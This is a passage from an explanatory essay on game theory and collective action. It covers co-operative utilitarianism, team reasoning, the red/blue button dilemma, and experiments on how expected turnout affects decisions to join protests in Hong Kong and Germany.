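Arguing that Whiff and Poof must act alike because they are in identical positions doesn't help either. In another of Regan's games, the result is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. People who insist on acting alike get 3. Hofstadter's superrational players, who rely on being similar rather than on belonging to a group, could raise the average to 3.2 if each pushed with a probability of 80%, which is still less than 4.

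Whiff could instead decide by how likely Poof is to push. If Poof pushes with probability p, pushing is worth 10p on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push when p is above 3/8. Pushing together is therefore risk-dominant as well as better. But if each thinks the probability of the other pushing is below 3/8, neither pushes, and each was right to think the other unlikely to push.

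### Co-operating with whoever else co-operates

Regan wanted a rule that would give the best possible result to whichever people followed it, however few they were, given what everyone else did. He proves that no rule can do this if it only picks out acts, such as pushing. His own rule, *co-operative utilitarianism*, also covers what people must find out about one another. Each person should:

1. Be ready to play a part in a joint effort to get the best result.
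2. Work out which other people are ready too, understand the situation, and have correctly worked out who else is ready.
3. Work out what everybody else will do.
4. Find the best combination of choices for the co-operators, given what the rest will do.
5. Do their own part in it.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, they recognise each other as co-operators and both push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff finds at the second step that he has nobody to co-operate with. His best choice is then not to push, as act-utilitarianism also requires. Regan compares him to a volunteer in an example by the philosopher Colin Strang. The volunteer offers to launch a lifeboat that needs two people, but he can only stand and wait if nobody else comes.

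The second step is the hard one. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to co-operate but each wrongly thinks the other is selfish, neither pushes and they get 6. Regan answers that they have then failed to follow the rule, because it requires them to identify each other correctly. Regan's guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help Whiff if he can't tell what Poof is like. Whiff also has to consider what Poof believes about him, and what Poof thinks Whiff believes. Regan shows that people can complete this reasoning in a finite number of steps without going in a circle. He thinks real co-operators need only a few of these beliefs, as long as they hold no false ones.

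### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

The game *Hi-Lo* simplifies the problem further. Two players each choose high or low. Each gets 2 if both choose high and 1 if both choose low. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

In experiments the overwhelming majority choose high, even when the options have neutral labels. Yet Gold and Sugden (2007) argue in *Theories of Team Agency* that ordinary game theory doesn't imply that they should. Ann should choose high if she thinks the probability that Bob will is above one third. She can reason that Bob is rational, so he will choose high if he expects her to, and she will choose high if she expects him to. But this reasoning is circular and works equally well for low, so knowing that they are both rational gives them no reason to favour high. Caring about each other wouldn't help either, since their payoffs are already equal. Theories in which players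 reason imperfectly do predict high, but it is strange to need imperfect reasoning to explain such an obvious choice.

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately proposed that people sometimes use *team reasoning*, in which a player asks which combination of choices would be best for the group and then does her part in it. Ann compares the four combinations, sees that both choosing high is best for the pair, and chooses high. She doesn't start with a probability that Bob will choose high, but she does need to assume that they both think of themselves as a team, want the same result for it, and know this about each other.

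Team reasoning can also recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where confessing is strictly dominant. According to Gold and Sugden, between 40% and 50% of people typically cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously and for money. The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that a recommendation to cooperate can come only from "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if someone cooperates, we have written down the wrong payoffs.

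Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs describe what each player wants as an individual, and that someone acting as a member of a pair may have a different aim. They also show that changing the payoffs wouldn't be enough to ensure cooperation. Suppose a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 0, while each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If both players care only about the pair's average payoff, which is 8 when both cooperate, 6 when neither does and 5 when only one does, the game has the same structure as Whiff and Poof's. Two perfectly unselfish people could therefore still both defect. To reach 8, they also have to ask what they should do as a pair.

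This challenges what the argument from dominance assumes about rationality, but not its three premises. It needs some reason to think as a team, though, and supporters of team reasoning disagree about whether rationality can provide one. Bacharach thought that people see a situation as a problem "for me" or "for us", much as they see a duck or a rabbit in the ambiguous drawing. The prisoner's dilemma may suggest either, because the players share an interest in cooperating but each can also double-cross the other. Sugden thinks a person may choose to adopt team reasoning, but that rationality doesn't require it.

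The philosopher Susan Hurley held that a person should join whichever group or individual effort best serves her goals. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, objects that we first have to know whether to judge by the individual's goals or the group's. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and David Gauthier both believe it is rational to think or cooperate in this way, but admit they haven't found an argument that shows it. So team reasoning makes cooperation rational for people who already think as a team, but a player who thinks only of herself can still confess without making a mistake.

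### When only some people think as a team

Bacharach allowed for pairs in which perhaps only one player reasons this way. Let ω (omega) be the probability that any given player thinks of the pair as a team, independently of the other. Assume that anyone who doesn't will defect. The team reasoners need a plan that works well for the pair on average, though neither knows whether the other is following it. With the averages of 8, 5 and 6 from above, a plan to cooperate gives the pair:

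8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)²

A plan to defect gives 6 for certain.

| ω | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates | Average result of the plan to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 48% | 36% | 5.84 |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 16% | 6.24 |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 6.96 |

Cooperating is the better plan when ω is above 50%, but the cutoff depends on how much harm a lone cooperator does. In Ann and Bob's original prisoner's dilemma, the pair's average payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does, so team reasoners should cooperate however rare they are. In Whiff and Poof's game, the cutoff is 75% if players who aren't team reasoners leave the button alone. It is also 75% in Aumann's stag hunt if those players play safe.

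One difficulty is whether to average before or after Ann learns that she is a team reasoner. The formula averages beforehand, so it includes cases in which she isn't one and Bob cooperates in vain. If she uses the knowledge that she is one, cooperating is worth 8ω + 5(1 − ω), which is above 6 whenever ω is above one third. So with ω at 40%, she would reject the plan beforehand and favour it afterwards. The formula is the better guide to choosing a plan, because if many pairs adopted cooperation with ω at 40%, they would average 5.84, which is less than the 6 they would get if everyone defected.

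A second objection is that ω brings back the kind of belief about the other player that team reasoning was supposed to replace. Bacharach's answer was that someone who comes to see a situation as a problem "for us" also gets a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This is a psychological claim, and a player's sense could easily be wrong. The exact value of ω doesn't matter in Hi-Lo, where high is the best plan at any ω above zero if players who don't use team reasoning pick at random. In the stag hunt, the best plan can depend on ω.

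### "What if everyone did that?"

Asking what the group should do doesn't immediately settle the choice between the red and blue buttons. Nobody dies if everyone presses the same button, whether red or blue. Gold and Sugden's version of team reasoning leads to a choice only when one combination of choices is better than all the others, and here many combinations tie for best.

People often judge an act by imagining that everyone did it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), using cases in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In one story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake and a much better hook goes on sale. If fewer than three people use it, the fish are unaffected. If more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of summer. John wants to use the hook. He has asked the other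 19 and knows that none of them will use it.

In one version, the others don't want to use the hook. In the other, they would all like to use it but hold back because they are worried about the fish. John would do no harm in either case, but 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook in the first version and only 44% in the second. In a further experiment, everyone was interested but committed to traditional fishing. When no number of users could harm the fish, 93% thought John could use the hook, compared with 51% when more than five users would wipe out the fish.

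People's answers varied a good deal around these averages. When Levine and colleagues gave the same people several versions with different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always approved of John's using the hook, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers, mostly where the number of people interested passed the threshold. The researchers had also excluded many participants for failing control questions, including 394 of the 1,000 in the first hook experiment. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker form of the same pattern, although about four in five gave the same answer to both stories they heard.

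The experiments are evidence of how a minority of people reason, but not of whether they reason well. John knows that the fish are safe, so anyone who tells him not to use the hook must have a reason other than its effects. One possible reason is fairness, since John would be taking advantage of the others' restraint.

Levine and colleagues think that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do an act, in which case only those who wanted to would do it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but that doesn't make dentistry wrong. If most people press blue when everyone feels free to press either button, nobody dies, and both buttons pass the test.

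Now suppose that most people press red, so the blue pressers die. They would have lived if nobody had felt free to press red, so red fails the test. Blue also fails, because nobody would have died if nobody had felt free to press blue. Either way, the test gives the same result for both buttons.

### Plans that allow for mistakes

The tie breaks if some people won't follow the plan. A commenter on the essay *Red vs Blue* argues that some people will press blue by accident, and that a blue majority protects them. The commenter would choose red if nobody made mistakes.

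Compare two plans for eight billion people, one in which everyone is supposed to press red and one in which everyone is supposed to press blue. Let e be the share who press the other button, whether by mistake or out of conviction. The deaths are:

| Share who press the other button (e) | Red plan | Blue plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 80 million | 0 |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 0 |
| 45% | 3.6 billion | 0 |
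| 55% | 0 | 3.6 billion |

As long as e is below one half, the red plan loses everyone who departs from it, and the blue plan loses nobody. In the last row, most people depart from the plan, so the blue plan fails because most people press red, while the red plan produces a blue majority.

The same is true of the group of seven in which each person slips 1% of the time. Under the red plan, there is about a 7% chance that at least one person presses blue and dies. The blue plan fails only if four or more people slip, and the chance of that is about one in three million. Yet all-red passed the test of trembling-hand perfection for self-interested players and all-blue failed it. The test is whether a single person would do better by switching, so a plan gets no credit for protecting people from their own mistakes.

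Even a purely self-interested member of the seven should prefer that everyone follow the blue plan. If everyone tries to press red, she has a 1% chance of pressing blue by mistake and dying. If everyone tries to press blue, her risk of dying is around one in seven million. But if the others follow the blue plan, she can lower her own risk further by trying to press red, so she has a slight reason to abandon the plan she prefers for the group.

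A plan to press blue needs room for mistakes. *Sawtooth Problems* describes a version for two best friends in which anyone who presses blue survives only if both do. If exactly one friend slips, that friend dies under the red plan, and the other dies under the blue plan. A higher threshold also leaves less room for mistakes. *Sawtooth Problems* mentions a Twitter poll in which blue needed 80% and got 66.5%, so two-thirds of the voters would have died if the vote had been real.

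The table also assumes that both plans lose the same share of followers, which is probably wrong. Departing from the red plan means risking one's life, by accident or on purpose, while fear is enough to make someone depart from the blue plan. Let b be the share who would press blue under a red plan, and q the probability that at least half would press red under a blue plan. Under the red plan, a share b of the population dies. Under the blue plan, there is a probability q that people die, and at most half of the population does. The blue plan therefore certainly has fewer expected deaths if q is below 2b. If 1% of people would press blue whatever the plan, the blue plan's chance of failure must be below 2% to guarantee this. If 10% would, it must be below 20%.

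Toddlers vote in Urban's version, so some people would certainly die under a red plan, but that gives only a rough idea of b. If one person in twenty presses at random, half of them press blue, and 200 million people die under a red plan. Blue is then the safer plan if its chance of failure is below 5%.

What a team should do also depends on its goal. Regan wants the best total result, and Bacharach also thought that a team member might make sacrifices for the group. Sugden sees teamwork as cooperation for mutual benefit. As Gold explains it, a plan qualifies only if each person gets more than she could guarantee alone and each person's participation is needed. A voter who makes no mistakes can already guarantee her survival by pressing red, and no single voter is needed in a large blue majority. So Sugden's version gives a self-interested voter no reason to press blue, even if the blue plan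 saves the most lives.

### When others won't follow the plan

The main objection to this reasoning is that nobody can carry out a plan alone. Even if the blue plan is the best one for humanity, a person who presses blue when most people press red dies without achieving it.

Supporters of group reasoning have answered this in different ways. One answer is to do one's part regardless. Some say, for example, that John mustn't use the hook even though his using it would do no harm. But John gives up only some extra fish, while a blue presser gives up her life. Regan sees little point in Whiff's pushing alone unless his example might persuade Poof to push next time. The button vote is private and happens once, so it can't set an example.

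Sugden's team reasoners act only if they have some assurance that the others will act too. The laboratory groups that talked before choosing had this assurance, but people who choose a button alone lack it, and polls in which nobody risked anything give only weak assurance. On Sugden's account, even a voter who is willing to act with the group may reasonably press red.

Regan and Bacharach don't require everyone to join in. Those who think as a team look for their best combination of choices, given what everybody else will do. They should press blue if their votes can give blue a majority, and red otherwise.

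The rule is the same as for a bloc of people who choose alike, but the reason for acting together is different. In a bloc, each person treats her own choice as evidence about the others or as the output of a shared procedure. Regan's co-operators need not think alike, but they must recognise one another, and strangers have no obvious way to do that in a secret vote.

Someone who wants to do her part has to estimate how many people will follow the plan and how many will press blue anyway. She can't work out either number from the best plan for a group that cooperates perfectly. If she is almost sure that too few people will follow the plan, team reasoning favors red, as self-interest does. If she expects enough people to follow it, team reasoning favors blue, although her own press is very unlikely to change the result.

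Some people justify such a press by saying that each participant earns a share of the credit for what the group achieves. Regan shows that this reasoning can lead to bad choices in a threshold game with 100 people, where each person who stays out produces 1 unit of good alone and the group produces a further benefit if at least 60 take part. Suppose the benefit is worth 110 and 99 others are taking part. The last person's share would be a hundredth of 110, which is more than 1, so she joins, although the group already has 39 more people than it needs and her unit of good is lost. Now suppose the benefit is worth 50 and exactly 59 others are taking part. Her share would be a sixtieth of 50, which is less than 1, so she stays out, and everyone loses the benefit of 50 that her joining would have secured.

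Regan's own rule avoids both mistakes because it selects the best combination of choices and doesn't divide up the result. In the first case, the best combination leaves out anyone beyond the sixtieth person, since they would be wasted. With the buttons, an unnecessary blue press wastes nothing if blue wins, and it adds to the margin that protects everyone if more people than expected press red.

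## Joining a protest when others are expected to go

Pressing blue has no downside if blue is going to win anyway, but joining a protest that is going to succeed anyway still takes an afternoon, and under some governments it can lead to a beating or prison. Protesters also don't know the threshold for success. On July 1, 2003, about half a million people in Hong Kong marched against a national security bill. The government withdrew it, and the chief executive, the head of government, eventually resigned. In 2014 hundreds of thousands marched there for the right to nominate candidates for chief executive and didn't get it, as Cantoni, Yang and colleagues recount in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019).

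As in the voting game, staying home costs nothing but isn't fully safe.

### The case for staying home

The economist Gordon Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, asked why a self-interested person would ever join an uprising. A better government benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Taking part is dangerous, and one more person hardly changes the chance of success. Suppose that success is worth 100 to each citizen and that going costs 5:

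| | Fails even if she goes | Succeeds only if she goes | Succeeds without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes | −5 | 95 | 95 |
| She stays home | 0 | 0 | 100 |

This is the voting game with larger numbers, so staying home isn't quite dominant. Going is better if her chance of being pivotal is above 5%, but in a crowd of thousands it is far lower. If the government were twice as bad and success were worth 200, the cutoff would still be 2.5%. Tullock therefore concluded that how badly a government treats its people doesn't help predict how likely they are to overthrow it. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) defends this surprising conclusion. Tullock expected governments to fall to coups by high officials, who are few enough for each to affect the outcome and can hope for a post under the next ruler.

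Yet crowds do seem to have swept some governments away, and many people march with no prospect of a post.

### What marchers may want besides success

Some rewards of protest don't depend on its outcome. Apolte's example is the feeling of having been part of a historic moment. Tullock knew of such rewards but doubted that they mattered much. According to research reviewed in *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021), climate protesters also act out of moral duty, worry or anger, a wish to show others where they stand, and enjoyment of the event. When Cantoni and colleagues asked 59 people why they had joined Hong Kong's 2017 march, 28 said they had believed it would produce political change, and 27 said that being politically active was an important part of their identity.

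Such motives can reverse the argument. If someone values doing her duty at 6, going gives her 1, 101 and 101 in the three columns of Tullock's table, while staying home gives her 0, 0 and 100. Going is now strictly dominant, so, as before, she does not need to guess the turnout.

Expected turnout matters to people whose reasons for going depend on how many others are there. In the next two tables, a large march succeeds, which is worth 10 to everyone, and a small one fails. If numbers protect and inspire, the payoffs might be:

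| | Few others go | Many others go |
|---|---|---|
| She goes | −4 | 12 |
| She stays home | 0 | 10 |

The police may arrest a protester in a small march, but they hold back in a large one, and she is glad to be there. Going is better than staying home if she thinks the chance of a large turnout is above two-thirds, so this is a kind of stag hunt.

If numbers make one person unnecessary, the payoffs might be:

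| | Few others go | Many others go |
|---|---|---|
| She goes | 3 | 8 |
| She stays home | 0 | 10 |

Here she feels needed at a small march, so going has a net payoff of 3. She isn't needed at a large march, so going leaves her 2 worse off. She should go if she thinks the chance of a large turnout is below 60%.

Suppose news raises her estimate of that chance from 50% to 80%. With the first set of payoffs she should now go instead of staying home, and with the second she should stay home instead of going. Economists call the decisions *strategic complements* when expecting more people to act gives each person more reason to act, and *strategic substitutes* when it gives each person less.

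### How a protest can snowball

If numbers protect, a small change in expectations can have a very large effect. Kuran (1989) used a model of this sort to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. We can see the effect in a simple case of Apolte's version. Everyone who rebels gets some satisfaction from it, but the government punishes them if it survives. Its chance of surviving is 100% if nobody rebels and falls in step with the share who do. People differ in how much they fear punishment, with the most fearful minding it twice as much as the least fearful, and everyone else spread evenly between them. If the satisfaction is worth three-quarters of the punishment to the least fearful person, then:

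| Share whom everyone expects to rebel | Chance of punishment | Share who then rebel |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 88% |

If people expect 40% to rebel, only 25% do, and once everyone has seen that turnout, nobody rebels. If they expect 60% to rebel, 88% do, and next time everyone joins. A rumour that raises expectations from 45% to 55% could therefore bring the government down, even though nobody has a new grievance. If the reward, such as a government post, were worth the same but came only with success, the tipping point would be about 69% instead of 50%.

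### The Hong Kong experiment

Most models of protest before 2019 assumed that decisions to protest were strategic complements. Cantoni and colleagues tested this assumption on students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology before the march of July 1, 2016.

A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go. They also asked each student to guess what share of the other participants planned to go and what share actually would, and paid a small bonus for each guess that came within two percentage points. About 17% of the students planned to go or thought they were more likely than not to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure and let all of them revise their guesses about actual turnout. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers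 1,234 students who completed all three surveys.

The message raised the expectations of students who had guessed too low and lowered those of students who had guessed too high. The numbers of marchers below follow from the percentages that the researchers report:

| | Had guessed below 17% | Had guessed above 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on expected turnout | +4.5 points | −9.5 points |
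| Marched without getting the message | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
| Marched after getting the message | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

In both groups, attendance moved opposite to expectations. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's chance of marching by about half a percentage point. This is strong evidence that the decisions were substitutes on average, because the message was randomly assigned and the two groups give separate tests. But only 37 students marched, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The fall in attendance among students who had guessed low is only borderline significant.

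The researchers relied on students' own reports of whether they had marched. To see whether students hid their politics, they compared answers to direct questions with answers to a *list experiment*, a method for measuring how many people in a group hold a view without identifying them. Students were as willing to admit supporting independence for Hong Kong when asked directly as in the list experiment, but they hid support for political violence. Since the march was peaceful and nobody had been arrested in the two weeks after it, students had little reason to lie about going.

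Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations. First, students may have seen a sufficiently large march as a shared good that others could provide, which fits the finding that those who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march. Second, students believed that a larger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a violent crackdown. Third, joining a small march is a stronger signal of commitment. Students who went after learning that fewer others planned to go had more strongly antiauthoritarian friends than other marchers, which fits this explanation. The researchers call all of this evidence suggestive, and they didn't ask students how likely they thought their own participation was to decide the outcome.

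### Climate marches

Jarke-Neuert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before the global climate strike of September 20, 2019. They told two-thirds of the participants what share of people surveyed in their city planned to go or leaned towards going (32.5% to 36.7%, depending on the city). People who had guessed too low then raised their estimate of actual turnout by about four percentage points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by five to six. In December, 11% said they had attended. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a person's chance of going by about two-thirds of a point. Fear of a crackdown is unlikely to explain this result in these cities.

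Without the random message, the researchers would have found the opposite, because people who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to go. That is probably because those who planned to go assumed that others were like them. So we can't learn how expectations affect protest just by asking marchers how many people they expected.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes in belief. The researchers' fitted curve implies that 59% would have attended if everyone had lowered their estimate of turnout by 40 points, but the message moved beliefs by only about five points.

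In Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023), Grischa Perino, one of the researchers, suggests that some people dislike crowds and packed trains, and that others stay home once they think the protest will be big enough without them. He advises organisers not to exaggerate expected turnout.

### Movements that grow when people expect a crowd

That advice would be wrong for some movements. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues studied two rallies of the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and in Erfurt in 2019. Before the rallies, they recruited 1,464 likely protesters through Facebook, some of whom supported the AfD and others the left-wing counterprotests. They gave each person either a low or a high expert forecast of turnout for each side. For Berlin the forecasts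 were 5,000 and 10,000.

A high forecast for their own side made AfD supporters about six percentage points less likely to say they would go, and left-wing supporters about six points more likely. The forecast for the opposing side made no significant difference to either group. These findings are mostly about intentions. The researchers also asked for a photo from the protest, but few people sent one from Berlin and nobody did from Erfurt. The photo data show effects in the same directions, but the effect is statistically significant only for left-wing supporters.

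Hager and colleagues think that the left had more social reasons to join a crowd. Its supporters knew more people who had protested and were more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs organised a procession with electronic music, while the AfD offered speeches. In a separate survey, 43% of Germans said they would praise the Berlin counterprotesters, compared with 20% for the AfD's marchers. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers had not registered them in advance, and with only two movements to compare, we can't tell which difference matters.

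Other studies find that people are more likely to protest when others do. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite one in which Chilean pupils were more likely to skip school on national protest days in 2011 if others in their network did, and another in which mobile phone coverage increased protests in Africa during economic downturns. Cantoni and colleagues object that such studies can't isolate the effect of expected turnout. People may also learn by phone or from friends when and where to meet, or how bad things are.

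The effect also depends on what people are asked to do. In *Activating Change* (Afridi, Basistha and colleagues, 2023), correcting people's low estimates of others' support made them more likely to sign a petition but didn't affect donations or whether they watched a video. Signing takes little effort, so people gain little by leaving it to others.

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to the assumptions in the payoff tables. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) found that learning about a large turnout made people think the movement was more effective, but didn't change their environmental attitudes or how they meant to vote. This supports the idea that large turnouts inspire confidence, but someone who thinks a movement is effective may also think it can do without her. *Emotional responses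 to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026) surveyed 1,375 people on the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group known for disruptive protest. Those who had experienced repression were more willing to break rules in future protests, even after controlling for their past activism. The survey can't show that repression caused this, but it is a reason to doubt that harsh policing always works as a simple cost, like the 5 in Tullock's table.

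### Why the results differ

Cantoni and colleagues expect substitutes in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests, because a larger march is more likely to provoke a crackdown. They expect complements when a government punishes every protest, because a bigger crowd can then only spread the risk, and also in a single uprising that will either topple the government or fail for good. The theorist Mehdi Shadmehr predicts substitutes when a movement's goals are modest and complements when it wants to overturn the whole system.

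These ideas may explain the difference between Hong Kong's yearly march and a revolution, but they don't explain why the two sides in Berlin, on the same day and under the same government, reacted in opposite ways to a forecast of their own turnout.

It may also matter who the others are. The Hong Kong students probably already knew whether their close friends would march, so the message mostly changed what they expected of other students. In the Chilean study, the others were people in the pupils' own networks. Someone may want to join her friends and still think a crowd of strangers doesn't need her. But the forecasts that encouraged left-wing Germans were also mostly about strangers, so this explanation doesn't cover every case either.

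### Rational choices and observed ones

The message changed some Hong Kong students' decisions, so either neither option was strictly dominant for those students, given what they cared about, or they weren't choosing by their payoffs. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the researchers measured what students believed and did, and only indirectly what they wanted. A student who goes because she expects a crowd and one who stays home for the same reason can both be rational, as the two small tables show.

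The results count against Tullock's picture of the purely self-interested citizen, even though a fall in attendance looks like the free riding he described. Students expected around 140,000 marchers, and the message changed their estimates by about 11,000. A change that small can't have moved anyone's chance of being pivotal from above 5% to below it. Someone with the payoffs in Tullock's table would have stayed home with or without the message. The students who dropped out must have had some other reason to go, which weakened once they thought more people would be there.

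People can also choose well given beliefs that turn out to be inaccurate. The Hong Kong message was true, since 17% did plan to march, but only 3% went. Students who had guessed low therefore made worse forecasts after reading it. On average, they expected about 13% of the participants to march, compared with about 8% among similar students who hadn't read it. Some of them probably stayed home because they thought the march would be well attended without them, but it was far smaller than they expected.
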